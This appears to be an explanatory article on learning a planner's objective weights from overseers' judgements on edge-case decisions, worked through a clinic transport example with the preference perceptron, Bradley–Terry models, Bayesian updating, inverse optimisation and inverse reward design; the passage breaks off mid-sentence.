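# Learning a planner's objective weights from human judgements on edge-case decisions

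## How can an optimal decision look wrong?

A planner is a computer program that searches the possible plans for a task and picks the one with the highest score. The task may be timing traffic lights, filling a university timetable or deciding what a chemical plant makes next. A designer builds the score from several goals, which usually conflict. A factory manager, for example, wants low stocks but never wants to run out. Someone has to decide how much each goal counts, which is hard to do in advance. Learning from human judgements is a way to do it afterwards. People review the planner's decisions and object to some, and a designer or a learning program uses the objections to correct the score.

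### Scores, weights and trade-offs

A plan's score is based on features, the measurable properties that count for or against it. Goals are rarely directly measurable. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) gives the example of a car that should minimise its passengers' discomfort. The designer can't measure discomfort directly, so they substitute something measurable, such as a satisfaction rating.

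The planner then multiplies each feature by a number, its objective weight, and adds up the products to get a weighted sum. This score is additive, meaning that each feature's contribution doesn't depend on the values of the others. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) points out that choosing one design requires a single score or something equivalent. The weighted sum is among the most common choices.

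Suppose a planner arranges transport to a clinic and scores each plan like this:

score = w1 × patients seen − w2 × longest wait in hours

The designer has set w1 to 1 and w2 to 0.1. One day the choice comes down to two plans.

| Plan | Patients seen | Longest wait | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 30 hours | 100 − 3 = 97 |
| B | 96 | 10 hours | 96 − 1 = 95 |

The planner picks A. The overseer is the person who reviews the planner's decisions and can reject, correct or compare them. The overseer sees that somebody will wait 30 hours and objects.

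The planner's arithmetic and search are correct. "Optimal" means only that no other plan scores higher by this formula, which subtracts three points for a 30-hour wait. The overseer objects to how the formula trades waiting time against patients seen. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a value trade-off as how much one objective must gain to make up for a loss on another. In a weighted sum, this is the trade-off ratio, one weight divided by another. Here w2/w1 is 0.1, so the planner will give up a tenth of a patient to shorten the longest wait by an hour, or accept up to ten more hours for each extra patient. Plan A sees four more patients than plan B but makes the longest wait 20 hours longer, which is five hours per extra patient and well within the limit.

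Only the ratio of the weights affects the planner's choice. With weights of (10, 1), the scores become 970 and 950, and the planner still chooses A. Shi and Knox use this to simplify the search for weights, because a designer with two features has to find only one number, and a designer with eight has to find seven.

A score also means little without the weights used to calculate it. *EvoSignal* (2026), a study of programs that control traffic signals, compares two programs in the same setting. One had a shorter travel time than the other (271.85 seconds against 277.74) and shorter queues (155.53 vehicles against 163.29), but a longer waiting time (41.98 seconds against 34.31). Raising the weights on travel time and queues reversed their ranking, so someone has to decide how much waiting time matters before either program can be called better.

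### Why designers cannot just write down the right weights

Units are the most obvious obstacle. If the clinic records waits in minutes instead of hours, w2 has to shrink sixtyfold for the planner to behave as before. This becomes a nuisance with many goals. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Curriculum-Based Course Timetabling with Continuity Across Semesters* (2026) had 19 weights to set. It asked people to score each goal's importance from zero to ten, then divided each goal's average score by a factor that allowed for the size of the numbers the goal produces. The study also asked people to rank the goals and choose between pairs of them, and dropped scores that contradicted a respondent's own rankings or choices.

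A deeper problem with importance scores is that the question is incomplete. Morton and Fasolo (2009), in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, regard direct questions about importance as meaningless and refuse to answer them. They treat weights as exchange rates. In the method they describe, each criterion can run from 0 for the worst available option to 100 for the best, so its weight should depend on how far apart those options are. If every flat in London is cramped, the flats differ little in space, so space should get a small weight, even from a buyer who cares a great deal about it. But in the two experiments of *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995), people's direct importance ratings did not respond to the range of outcomes. Their answers adjusted more when the questions made them compare specific improvements,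 but still less than the theory requires. The clinic's score uses raw hours, so w2 need not change with the range. But a rating of "seven out of ten" for waiting still has to be converted to a rate per hour, and the rating doesn't show how many hours the person had in mind.

Morton and Fasolo note that people are reluctant to express trade-offs. In the energy-planning study *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026), one of eleven stakeholders declined to weight the environmental objectives, saying that long professional experience made it difficult to state general preferences. Committees also struggle with trade-offs. Awad, Anderson and colleagues (2020) observe in *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion* that ethical codes for AI list values such as safety and autonomy without settling what to do when two of them conflict. They cite the German guidelines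 for automated vehicles, which forbid offsetting victims against one another but add that programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

*Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization* (Dixit, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studied a Dow chemical plant that makes eight products. An interview with one of the plant's schedulers easily produced a list of goals, including steady production cycles and stocks within certain bounds. It was unclear how much each goal counted, so the researchers estimated the weights from 70 past schedules. The estimate gave zero weight to the cost of holding stock, the only goal with a readily known price. An expert scheduler confirmed that the staff never calculate that cost and use target ranges instead. A designer who started from the accounts would have based the score on this cost, and a version of the model with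 only that term predicted far lower stocks than the real schedules held.

The scheduler rejected other readings of the weights. On paper, the staff seemed to balance gaps in production against stock levels, but the scheduler said they hardly ever idle the plant on purpose. I think most designers would agree that past behaviour is better evidence than a questionnaire, but it can still mislead. Dixit and colleagues warn that a wrong objective can lead to unreasonable plans and eventually make users lose trust in the whole model.

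Describing the trade-off in words does not reliably solve the problem either. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, gave a language model a very detailed description of a target score and asked it to write the score as code. A second model had written the description with access to the target's code, so it was probably more exact than anything a person could supply. When the target was only the average speed of traffic, the new score ranked simulated runs just as the target did, an agreement of 1.00 on a scale from −1 to 1. Agreement was only 0.17 for a target that traded speed against safe distances, though it reached 0.84 for a diabetes target that combined cost with the risk of death.

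People's accounts of their own priorities have a similar limit, which matters because a planner's score needs weights on measurable features. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares what people say they value in AI responses with what they reward. Stated priorities matched the broad attributes of the responses people favoured, but on average hardly matched measurable features of the text.

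### What makes a case an edge case

Wrong weights can go unnoticed for a long time because on most days they lead to the same decisions as the right ones. Suppose the clinic's planner must choose between a plan that sees 98 patients with a longest wait of 9 hours and one that sees 90 with a longest wait of 8. The first plan wins at any trade-off ratio below 8 patients per hour of waiting. A designer who set the ratio at 0.1 and another who set it at 2 would see the same decision, and both would conclude that their weights work.

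*Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) reports that, in simulations of human arm movement, varying the distance weight over three orders of magnitude hardly changed behaviour when the score had no term for effort. When the score included effort, the balance between the two terms mattered. If behaviour in familiar conditions is insensitive to the weights, a designer can get adequate behaviour there without choosing them precisely, but that behaviour is weak evidence that the weights are right.

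In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) describe an engineer who chooses weights that make a self-driving car drive well in some representative traffic scenes. Further testing then tends to reveal an "edge-case" environment where the score rewards the wrong behaviour.

An edge case is a situation, often rare, in which the current weights lead to a decision that people may reject. A rare situation is not always an edge case. If, on an unusual day, one plan sees more patients and also has the shorter wait, the planner will choose it under any positive weights. Whether a situation is an edge case also depends on the particular weights. With weights of (1, 0.3), plan B would have beaten plan A by 93 to 91, and the overseer would have had no reason to object.

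### Four possible faults

The objection to plan A is evidence of misspecification, a mismatch between the score the planner maximises and what people want. It does not prove that the weights are to blame. There are four possible faults:

- The weights may be wrong, so that an hour of waiting costs too little.
- A feature may be missing or badly formed: the overseer may care how ill the waiting patient is, or may think the thirtieth hour far worse than the third.
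- The planner's model of the world may be wrong, for instance because it uses outdated travel times and nobody would really wait 30 hours.
- The overseer may be mistaken, having noticed the long wait and overlooked the four people whom plan B leaves without a visit.

Methods for learning weights often set some of these aside. He and Dragan assume that the planner's model of the world is sound and that some set of weights gives the desired behaviour in every environment, but either assumption can fail. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, caution that a weighted sum, though simple to implement, may not capture the intended behaviour at all.

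People often leave out features even when they know their subject. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students what had mattered in choosing a business school, then showed them a longer list. The 62 students with usable answers ticked an average of 13.6 objectives as relevant, but had come up with only 6.0 of these themselves. About 71% had overlooked at least one of their own top five. So although the Dow interview produced a list of goals easily, the list may still have been incomplete.

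Overseers can only judge what they can see. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a simulated robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Two of the researchers watched videos of robots at work and rated whether each robot had completed its task. Their ratings correlated strongly with the benchmark score for simple manipulation (0.78) but only weakly for assistive tasks like scratching (0.36), where success depends on forces that a video barely shows. The study had only two raters, but it is easy to believe that such forces are hard to judge from video.

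### The feedback loop

Whatever the fault, the practical response is to repeat a cycle in which the planner decides, the overseer reviews the decision, and someone adjusts the score. Designers already work this way, mostly by hand, and He and Dragan say that for many systems the process never ends.

Tuning weights by hand is slow. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners with advanced degrees to tune the eight weights of a simulated moon lander until the weights matched an expert's preferences between pairs of video clips. Five participants saw only the scores that their weights gave to each clip. They made about 50 adjustments on average, and landers trained on their final weights touched down on the pad 20% of the time. The other six also saw a running measure of agreement with the expert. They made about 44 adjustments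 on average, and their landers touched down on the pad 63% of the time. The groups were very small and results varied widely within them, so the exact gap is unreliable. Still, trained people found the task laborious even with a fixed list of features and an expert's choices to work from.

Having a program adjust the weights would save labour, but someone still has to decide what changes an objection justifies. If the clinic's designer responds to the overseer by raising w2 from 0.1 to 0.3, the planner will choose B, as the overseer wished, but the new weights will also apply to every later decision. If the next choice is between 100 patients with a 30-hour wait and 95 with a 10-hour wait, the planner will pick the second, by 92 to 91. That leaves out five patients, when the overseer had agreed to leave out four and was never asked about a fifth. A smaller increase in w2 would have satisfied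 the original objection without this result, and reviewing different cases might have shown where the overseer's limit lies. Another overseer might set a different limit, or the same one might change it next year.

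## How does a judgement become a change in the weights?

When an overseer prefers plan B to plan A, the right weights must give B the higher score. Many sets of weights usually meet this condition. Methods for learning from judgements differ mainly in which set they pick and how much they allow for the overseer being wrong.

### From a preference to an inequality

Write w for the list of weights and φ(a) for the list of plan a's features, so that the plan's weighted sum is w · φ(a). Someone who prefers plan b to plan a must have weights for which

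w · φ(b) > w · φ(a), or equivalently w · (φ(b) − φ(a)) > 0.

The bracket lists what changes when b replaces a. In the clinic example waiting counts against a plan, so hours of waiting enter as negative numbers: plan A is (100, −30) and plan B is (96, −10). Replacing A with B changes the features by (−4, +20), which means four fewer patients and twenty fewer hours. The inequality becomes

20 × w2 > 4 × w1, or w2/w1 > 0.2.

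The overseer's verdict rules out the designer's ratio of 0.1 and every other ratio up to 0.2, and leaves all the higher ones open.

The same thing happens with more features. Each possible set of weights is a point in a space with one dimension per feature, and each verdict cuts that space in half with a flat boundary through the origin, ruling out the weights on one side. The weights that agree with every verdict form a cone, because multiplying them all by the same positive number changes no decision. If no weights agree with every verdict, either somebody made a mistake or a weighted sum of these features is the wrong form for the score.

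### What different judgements reveal

An overseer may choose between two plans, reject a plan without explanation, edit it, or let it through. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats each of these judgements as a choice from a set of options, even when nobody has written the options down. To learn from a judgement, a program needs the set of options the person could have chosen from and the plan each option stands for.

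Suppose the clinic has a third plan, C, under which it sees 90 patients and the longest wait is 2 hours. C beats A if the trade-off ratio is above about 0.36, and it beats B if the ratio is above 0.75, so the overseer's possible responses have quite different consequences.

| Judgement | Meaning | Ratios that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses B when shown A and B | B is better than A | Above 0.2 |
| Edits A and ends up with B | B is better than A | Above 0.2 |
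| Picks B after studying A, B and C | B is the best of the three | 0.2 to 0.75 |
| Rejects A and names no alternative | Some other plan is better than A | Above 0.2, or any |
| Approves A | A is the best plan, or good enough | Below 0.2, or any |

A bare rejection is hard to interpret because it depends on what the overseer expected. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded and punished a robot according to how well it did relative to their expectations. On this view, a punishment means that the robot did worse than some other behaviour the person had in mind, which the program may never have seen. If the clinic's overseer was thinking of B or C, rejecting A implies a ratio above 0.2. But the overseer may have imagined seeing all 100 patients with a 10-hour wait, which may not be possible. That plan beats A under any positive weights, so the rejection would be no evidence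 about the trade-off.

Approval is ambiguous too. In *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021) interpret the absence of a correction as "good enough" and leave the weights unchanged. This seems the safer reading for an overseer who checks many plans a day and has not compared each one with the alternatives. The drawback is that if people object only to long waits, w2 can only go up, because the program learns nothing from the plans they accept.

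When a person edits a plan, it is unclear how hard they looked for improvements. Someone who pushes a robot's arm aside could have pushed it in many other directions. Jeon and colleagues describe a strong reading, in which the chosen push was the best one possible, and a weaker reading, in which the new movement is simply an improvement on the old one. For the clinic, the strong reading would place the ratio between 0.2 and 0.75, provided the overseer knew that C was available. The timing of a correction may also carry information. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) derives one set of preferences from how a person corrects a robot and another from when they correct it, by comparing the robot's behaviour at different moments before the person stepped in.

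Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, measured how much each form of feedback narrows the weights in a small simulated grid world, assuming a teacher who never makes mistakes. With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations of the best behaviour narrowed the weights most, because each one implies that the demonstrated path beats every alternative. A comparison, a correction or an emergency stop gives only one inequality. With unlimited feedback, comparisons did best, because a teacher can also use them to rank two mediocre paths, and a demonstration of the best path doesn't show which of those is better. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were likewise most useful early on, and comparisons were better for fine-tuning.

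The order can change when the important cases are rare. In another of Larian and colleagues' test worlds, where the main danger was lava, the learner learned more from emergency stops than from comparisons between randomly chosen paths. The stops mostly came just before the robot entered the lava, while two random paths seldom differed in how much lava they touched. An overseer who objects only to shocking decisions may therefore provide more useful evidence than one who ranks ordinary ones.

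### The preference perceptron

The simplest way to act on a correction is to move the weights in its direction. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, studied a system that proposes something, such as a page of search results, and a user who responds with something slightly better. They call this coactive learning. The user never has to find the best possible answer or give anything a numerical score. Their basic algorithm, the preference perceptron, works like this:

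1. Set all the weights to zero.
2. Propose the plan y that scores highest under the current weights.
3. Receive from the user an improved plan, ȳ.
4. Add φ(ȳ) − φ(y) to the weights, and return to step 2 for the next case.

The update raises the weight of whatever the improved plan has more of and lowers the weight of whatever it has less of. Schmittle and colleagues derive the same rule another way. They define a penalty that grows with the margin by which the system's plan scores better than the user's under the current weights, and take one step in the direction that reduces it fastest.

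The clinic's planner starts from the designer's weights, (1, 0.1), instead of zero. The correction from A to B is (−4, +20). Adding all of it, or only a hundredth of it, gives these results:

| Step | Weights | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0.1) | 97 | 95 |
| 0.01 | (0.96, 0.30) | 87 | 89.16 |
| 1 | (−3, 20.1) | −903 | −489 |

Both steps make the planner choose B, as the overseer wished. But after the full step the weight on patients is negative, so each patient seen lowers the score. A plan to close the clinic for the day would score 0, which is higher than A, B or C.

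Shivaswamy and Joachims can use full steps because they start from zero, where the step size scales all the weights equally and so doesn't change any decision. With other starting weights, the step size can greatly affect decisions. A step of 0.01 from (1, 0.1) has the same effect as a full step from (100, 10), so using a small step means trusting the designer's weights over any single correction. The right step size also depends on the units. If the clinic recorded waits in minutes, the correction would be (−4, +1200), and after a step of 0.01 the planner would give up about 750 patients to shorten the longest wait by an hour.

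A step of 0.005 would have been enough here. It gives weights of (0.98, 0.20), and B wins by 92.08 to 92. The ratio is then about 0.204, which satisfies the overseer. Unlike a ratio of 0.3, it doesn't commit the clinic to leaving out a fifth patient in the next case.

Shivaswamy and Joachims also give a version in which the steps shrink over time and, after each update, the program moves the weights to the nearest point in an allowed set. This helps only if the designer chooses the set well. If the clinic only banned negative weights, the full step would end at (0, 20.1), and seeing patients would stop counting against a plan but still not count in its favour.

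In *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016) used coactive learning to train two real robots to do household chores and check out groceries. Users could pick a better movement from a ranked list, move the arm by hand to shift one point on its path, or drag that point on a screen. Showing a robot with many joints the ideal movement from start to finish is difficult, and improving one bad point is much easier. Users trained the robots with only a few corrections, which took a few minutes.

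### Why the planner's mistakes become smaller

Suppose the overseer's weights are w*, which nobody can observe. The regret of a decision is the value of the best available plan minus the value of the plan the planner chose, both measured by w*. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that the average regret of the preference perceptron falls as corrections accumulate, as long as the corrections are good enough.

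They measure "good enough" with a number α between 0 and 1. A correction is α-informative if it recovers at least a fraction α of the regret. If the overseer's weights are (1, 1), for example, then A is worth 70, B is worth 86 and C is worth 88. Choosing A loses 18 points compared with C, and correcting it to B recovers 16 of them, so α can be as high as 0.89. Corrections sometimes fall short of this standard or make things worse. A slack term, ξ, covers the shortfall in each case. The algorithm needs to know neither α nor ξ, which appear only in the guarantee. After T decisions,

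average regret ≤ (sum of the ξ's) / (αT) + 2R‖w*‖ / (α√T).

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and ‖w*‖ is the length of the overseer's list of weights. R is an upper limit on the length of any plan's feature list. The proof has four steps.

1. The weights grow slowly. Each update adds φ(ȳ) − φ(y). The squared length of the new weights is the old squared length, plus the squared length of the addition, plus 2w · (φ(ȳ) − φ(y)). That last term is never positive, because the planner chose y for having the highest score under w. The addition is no longer than 2R. After T updates, therefore, the length of the weights is at most 2R√T.
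2. Good corrections pull the weights towards the overseer's. Each update changes w · w* by w* · (φ(ȳ) − φ(y)), which is exactly what the correction gained by the overseer's own standard. After T updates, w · w* equals the total gain.
3. The product of two lists cannot exceed the product of their lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). The total gain is therefore at most 2R√T × ‖w*‖.
4. By the definition of α, the total gain is at least α times the total regret, minus the total slack. Combining this with step 3 and dividing by αT gives the bound.

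If the planner kept making equally bad choices, the total gain from correcting them would grow in proportion to T. The total can grow no faster than √T, so the choices must improve on average.

The guaranteed improvement is slow. Suppose the overseer's weights are (1, 0.3), every correction is perfect, and none changes the features by more than the swap from A to B. The same proof then guarantees average regret below one patient per decision only after about 450 decisions. Shivaswamy and Joachims show that no algorithm can improve on the 1/√T rate in general. Their counterexample is a sequence of cases that each depend on a feature no earlier case involved, so nothing learned from one case helps with the next.

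The guarantee also applies to average regret, not to the accuracy of the weights. A planner can have low average regret and a badly wrong ratio between weights if the cases that depend on that ratio are rare, as many edge cases are. The guarantee also assumes that w* stays constant.

The evidence on real corrections is encouraging but limited. Shivaswamy and Joachims reanalysed records of 16 undergraduates using Google to answer ten questions. They built a "corrected" ranking for each search by moving the results the student clicked to the top. Five assessors rated the corrected ranking better in about 60% of cases and worse in about 10%. In simulations with film ratings, regret dropped substantially within tens of corrections, but it did not fall to zero when the ratings departed from the linear score the algorithm assumed.

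### Allowing for inconsistent choices

The perceptron takes every correction at face value. Real overseers sometimes choose the plan that they would rank lower on reflection, and presumably do so more often when the plans are close. The usual way to represent this is the Bradley–Terry or logistic model, which Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, describe as the predominant approach to learning from pairwise choices. In the clinic's case it gives

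probability of choosing B over A = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (score of B − score of A))).

β measures how sharply the person distinguishes between scores. If β is 0, the person is equally likely to choose either option, and if it is very large, the person always picks the higher score and the model reduces to the inequality. With w1 and β both set to 1, an overseer whose ratio is 0.1 would choose B over A 12% of the time. The probability rises to 50% at a ratio of 0.2, 88% at 0.3 and nearly 100% at 1.

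A program fits the model by searching for the weights that make the observed choices most probable. Each step resembles the perceptron's update, except that the program multiplies it by the probability the model had given to the option the person rejected. A surprising verdict therefore moves the weights much further than an expected one. When the person chooses B, the multiplier is 0.88 at the designer's weights, where that choice is surprising, but would be only 0.10 at (0.96, 0.30).

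The overall size of the weights now matters. Weights of (10, 3) lead to the same plans as weights of (1, 0.3), but they imply much more consistent choices between plans. Multiplying the weights by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten, so the program can't determine both from choices alone and has to fix either β or the overall size of the weights.

Fitting the weights to a single judgement also makes the best-fitting ratio infinite, because raising the ratio always makes the choice of B over A more probable. The program needs another constraint, such as a limit on the weights or a prior distribution over them.

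The model can also be wrong about people. Pukdee and colleagues prove that it can represent a set of choice probabilities only if each option can be given a number so that the odds between any two options equal the ratio of their numbers. Suppose people prefer B to A by odds of 3 to 1, and C to B by 2 to 1. Under the model, they must then prefer C to A by 6 to 1. If they don't, fitting the model still finds the closest probabilities it can represent, with more importance given to the pairs that people compared most often. Two clinics whose overseers have identical views could therefore end up with different weights if one clinic reviewed mostly long waits.

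### Keeping several possible weights in play

A program can use Bayesian inference to keep a probability for each possible set of weights instead of settling on one. Jeon and colleagues give a single rule for all their forms of feedback. The program multiplies the earlier probability of each set of weights by the probability that a person with those weights would have made this judgement, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

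Suppose the clinic's designer considers three ratios equally likely, and the overseer then chooses B over A. If β is 1, the designer's beliefs change as follows.

| Ratio | Belief before | Probability of choosing B | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33% | 12% | 6% |
| 0.3 | 33% | 88% | 44% |
| 1 | 33% | Nearly 100% | 50% |

The designer's original ratio is now unlikely but still possible, since the overseer might have made a mistake. If β were set to 0.1, to model much more erratic overseers, the same verdict would leave the ratio of 0.1 with a probability of 25%. A wrong β therefore makes the program learn too much or too little from each judgement.

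To choose an action, the planner can average over its beliefs. The average ratio after the verdict is 0.64, which gives B a score of 89.6, C 88.7 and A 80.9. The planner picks B, but its beliefs also show an even chance that C is better, which a single set of weights would not show.

The starting beliefs can be less arbitrary than three equal shares. The designer presumably chose 0.1 because it gave sensible plans in the cases they had in mind. Jeon and colleagues describe a method that treats hand-written weights as evidence about the right weights. It assumes that the hand-written weights produce good behaviour in the situations the designer tested, but treats their effect elsewhere as uncertain. Since a wide range of ratios often fits the familiar cases, 0.1 would be only one candidate among many.

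*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) applies the Bayesian approach to robots that assist human movement. The program compares how two settings affected the user, records which one the user preferred, and updates its estimates of both the user's priorities and β. Because the program learns β from the choices, nobody has to guess it, but Park and Collins have so far tested the method only on simulated users.

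### Learning from plans that experts have already made

Many organisations have a record of judgements before they have a planner, in the plans their staff drew up by hand. Inverse optimisation uses these plans, reversing the usual process of finding the best plan for a given objective. It assumes that each plan was the best available, or nearly so, and looks for an objective that would explain it.

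If the expert's plan x was the best, then w · φ(x) ≥ w · φ(x′) for every other possible plan x′. This is the inequality for a pairwise choice, repeated for each plan the expert could have chosen instead. An expert's plan seldom scores best under any simple formula, so most methods allow a shortfall ε for each plan and find the weights that minimise the total shortfall. The designer has to rule out setting every weight to zero, because all plans would then tie and the total shortfall would be zero.

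The Dow study by Dixit and colleagues is an unusually detailed example. The plant makes its eight products in a fixed order on a single production unit, and the schedulers decide how long to run each product in each cycle. Each of the 70 schedules covers 200 time periods. Such a problem has far too many possible schedules to list, so the program built up a list of rivals as it went along:

1. It found the weights that best explained the real schedules against the rivals on the list so far.
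2. It used those weights to plan each historical case afresh.
3. Wherever a new plan beat the real schedule by more than the allowed shortfall, it added the new plan to the list and started again.

One of the score's seven terms was the cost of holding stock. Four penalised stock below or above a target range at the start or end of a product's run, and two penalised irregular cycle lengths and gaps in production. The researchers fitted the weights to 50 schedules and tested them on the other 20, using five random splits. They measured error by comparing predicted stock levels with those in the real schedules. A score with five terms predicted better than holding cost alone, and the full seven-term score predicted better still.

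While holding cost had zero weight, falling below a target range carried a far heavier penalty than exceeding it, and the penalties on irregular cycles and production gaps were fairly large. The researchers turned the weights into 11 statements about how schedulers think and showed them to an expert scheduler, who confirmed nine. The scheduler agreed, for instance, that running short is worse than overstocking, because a shortage loses sales when demand is unexpectedly high.

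One of the two rejected statements was that schedulers care more about stock at the end of a run than at the start. The scheduler said that, if anything, the opposite was true, because later revisions can still change how a run ends. The researchers also fitted a version of the model with separate weights for each quarter of the schedule. Its penalty for low stock was larger at the start of a run than at the end, especially in the early periods, as the scheduler's comment would suggest. So the model with constant weights had predicted the schedules reasonably well, but its weights were a misleading guide to the priorities behind them.

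When the weights could vary over time, the penalty for low stock at the start of a run fell over the course of the schedule, while the penalty for irregular cycles rose. The scheduler's explanation was that only the first few periods contain firm orders, so meeting them comes first, whereas later periods rest on forecasts that will change, and regular cycles hedge against that uncertainty. Letting the weights also vary by product improved the predictions further, but raised the fitting time from about 10,000 seconds to nearly 60,000.

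The interview makes the weights much more believable than a good fit alone would. But it was with one scheduler, while several had made the plans and the model treated them all as a single person. The scheduler judged only the direction of each finding, not the size of any weight. Dixit and colleagues also caution that a large penalty for running short of one product might mean that the product matters more, or that its forecasts are always too low.

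### When the experts' plans are not very good

A side effect of tolerating a shortfall is that the method looks for weights that make an expert's plan appear as good as possible even when the plan was poor. In *Outperformance Inverse Optimization*, Kitaoka (2026) calls these compromise weights.

Suppose a tired scheduler at the clinic chose a plan with 95 patients and a 12-hour wait when A, B and C were available. Plan B is better on both counts, so no positive weights would make the scheduler's choice the best one. The weights that minimise the shortfall have a ratio of exactly 0.2, at which A and B tie. This is the worst ratio to end up with, because the slightest change could make the planner choose A again.

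Kitaoka's method instead searches for weights whose best plan is at least as good as the expert's on every feature. It measures the gap between the best score of any available plan and the best score among plans that meet that condition. For the tired scheduler, B is the only such plan, and the gap is zero for any ratio between 0.2 and 0.75.

Kitaoka compared this measure with the usual shortfall in five sets of experiments, changing nothing else about the learning procedure. The new measure did better in 14 of 15 comparisons. The clearest results were on a packing problem in which Kitaoka deliberately spoiled some of the optimal choices. Two methods using the new measure matched or beat every spoiled decision in at least 76% of runs, whatever the number of features. Methods using the usual shortfall did so in at most 16%. The new measure did worse once, also on the packing problem, with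 a learning procedure that probably had too little time to converge.

This corrects for carelessness but not for bad priorities. No other plan beats A on both counts, so if a scheduler had chosen A, Kitaoka's method would look for weights that favour A, just as the usual method does. Evidence against the trade-off has to come from someone who disagrees with it, like the overseer.

### What one judgement leaves open

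The overseer's verdict on A and B requires a ratio above 0.2. Ratios of 0.3 and 1 both satisfy this, but they lead to different decisions when plan C is available.

| Plan | Patients seen | Longest wait | Score at ratio 0.3 | Score at ratio 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 30 hours | 91 | 70 |
| B | 96 | 10 hours | 93 | 86 |
| C | 90 | 2 hours | 89.4 | 88 |

At a weight of 0.3, the planner chooses B. At a weight of 1, it chooses C, which leaves out six more patients to save eight hours of waiting. The verdict doesn't help decide between these weights, because it concerned a swap that saved five hours for each patient left out. Moving from B to C saves only an hour and twenty minutes for each additional patient left out.

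A range of ratios fits the judgements, so a method that returns a single ratio has to choose it on some other basis. The perceptron returned about 0.31 with a step size of 0.01, and would have returned 0.204 with half that step. Some forms of inverse optimisation choose a point near the middle of the range, which is a sensible convention but adds no evidence about what the overseer wants.

Asking the same question again does not help much either. In *Pooled Inverse Optimization*, Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi (2026) analyse someone who repeatedly faces the same decision, such as a patient who records their diet for months. They prove that when the score is linear and the decision is the only best one, a whole cone of weights explains it, and further observations of the same decision cannot shrink the cone. More diet records show more exactly what the patient eats but do not narrow down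 the priorities behind it beyond that cone, so they report the whole cone instead of a single set of weights.

Even unlimited feedback of every kind can fail to determine the weights if it all comes from one setting. Larian and colleagues prove this for cases where a second setting allows trade-offs that the first does not. If a clinic always fills its 90 appointments, its plans differ only in waiting time. Its overseer could compare plans for years and establish only that shorter waits are better. If the clinic could then see more patients, none of those judgements would show how many hours of waiting an extra patient is worth. A choice between B and C would show whether the ratio is above or below 0.75.

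## Which decisions should be shown to people?

A clinic's planner might produce hundreds of plans a month, and the overseer has time to study only a few. Larger systems have even more cases to review. He and Dragan tested their method on a simulated car changing lanes, where two other cars and two traffic cones could start in about 274,000 arrangements. Nobody can review that many, and the designer would learn nothing from most of them, because a wide range of weights leads to the same driving. The cases worth showing are those where a person's answer would distinguish between weights that are still plausible.

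### What the designer's weights leave open

To find such cases, a program needs an estimate of which weights are plausible before anyone has raised an objection. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the weights the designer wrote down. It treats them as evidence about what the designer wanted in the situations the designer considered, rather than as a full definition of what to do everywhere.

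In their example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot that has to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. She tests it on maps of grass and dirt. Later the robot comes to a patch of lava. Alice set no penalty for lava, so a robot that maximises her score may drive through it. But a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on her test maps, so her weights are no evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

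Inverse reward design makes this precise with a model of the designer. Let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote, w* the weights that capture what they want, and φ̃ the average features of the plans that w̃ produces in the tested situations. Then

probability of writing w̃, given w* ∝ e^(β × w* · φ̃).

In other words, designers tend to write weights that produce good plans in the situations they test, and β measures how reliably they do so. Bayesian inference works backwards from the written weights to give a probability for each possible w*. The calculation must divide by the sum of the same expression over all the weights the designer might have written. Otherwise it would favour any w* that gives high scores to every plan, good or bad.

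If the clinic's designer tested only ordinary days, when ratios of 0.1, 0.3 and 1 all lead to the same plan, the method would assign these ratios almost equal probabilities.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this uncertainty to make robots cautious. Their robots sampled several plausible sets of weights and chose the route with the best worst-case score. In simulation, the robots avoided lava that the designer had forgotten to penalise, even when they had only 50 raw sensor readings and no feature that identified lava. The method did much worse when a classifier first labelled each patch of ground as dirt, grass or target. The robot's behaviour then depended on the labels, which are not a weighted sum of the sensor readings, so the method had to find weights on the readings that matched this behaviour and also estimate how uncertain those weights were.

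A cautious robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note. A cautious planner's choice also depends on what the scores are measured against. With ratios of 0.1, 0.3 and 1, the clinic's plan A has a worst score of 70, B of 86 and C of 88, so a cautious planner picks C and leaves out ten patients. If the designer instead measures each plan's gain or loss relative to A, the worst cases become 0 for A, −2 for B and −7.2 for C, and the planner picks A. Caution therefore can't settle what the clinic should do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to dealing with wrong objectives.

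### How much an answer would teach

A common way to choose a question is by its expected information gain:

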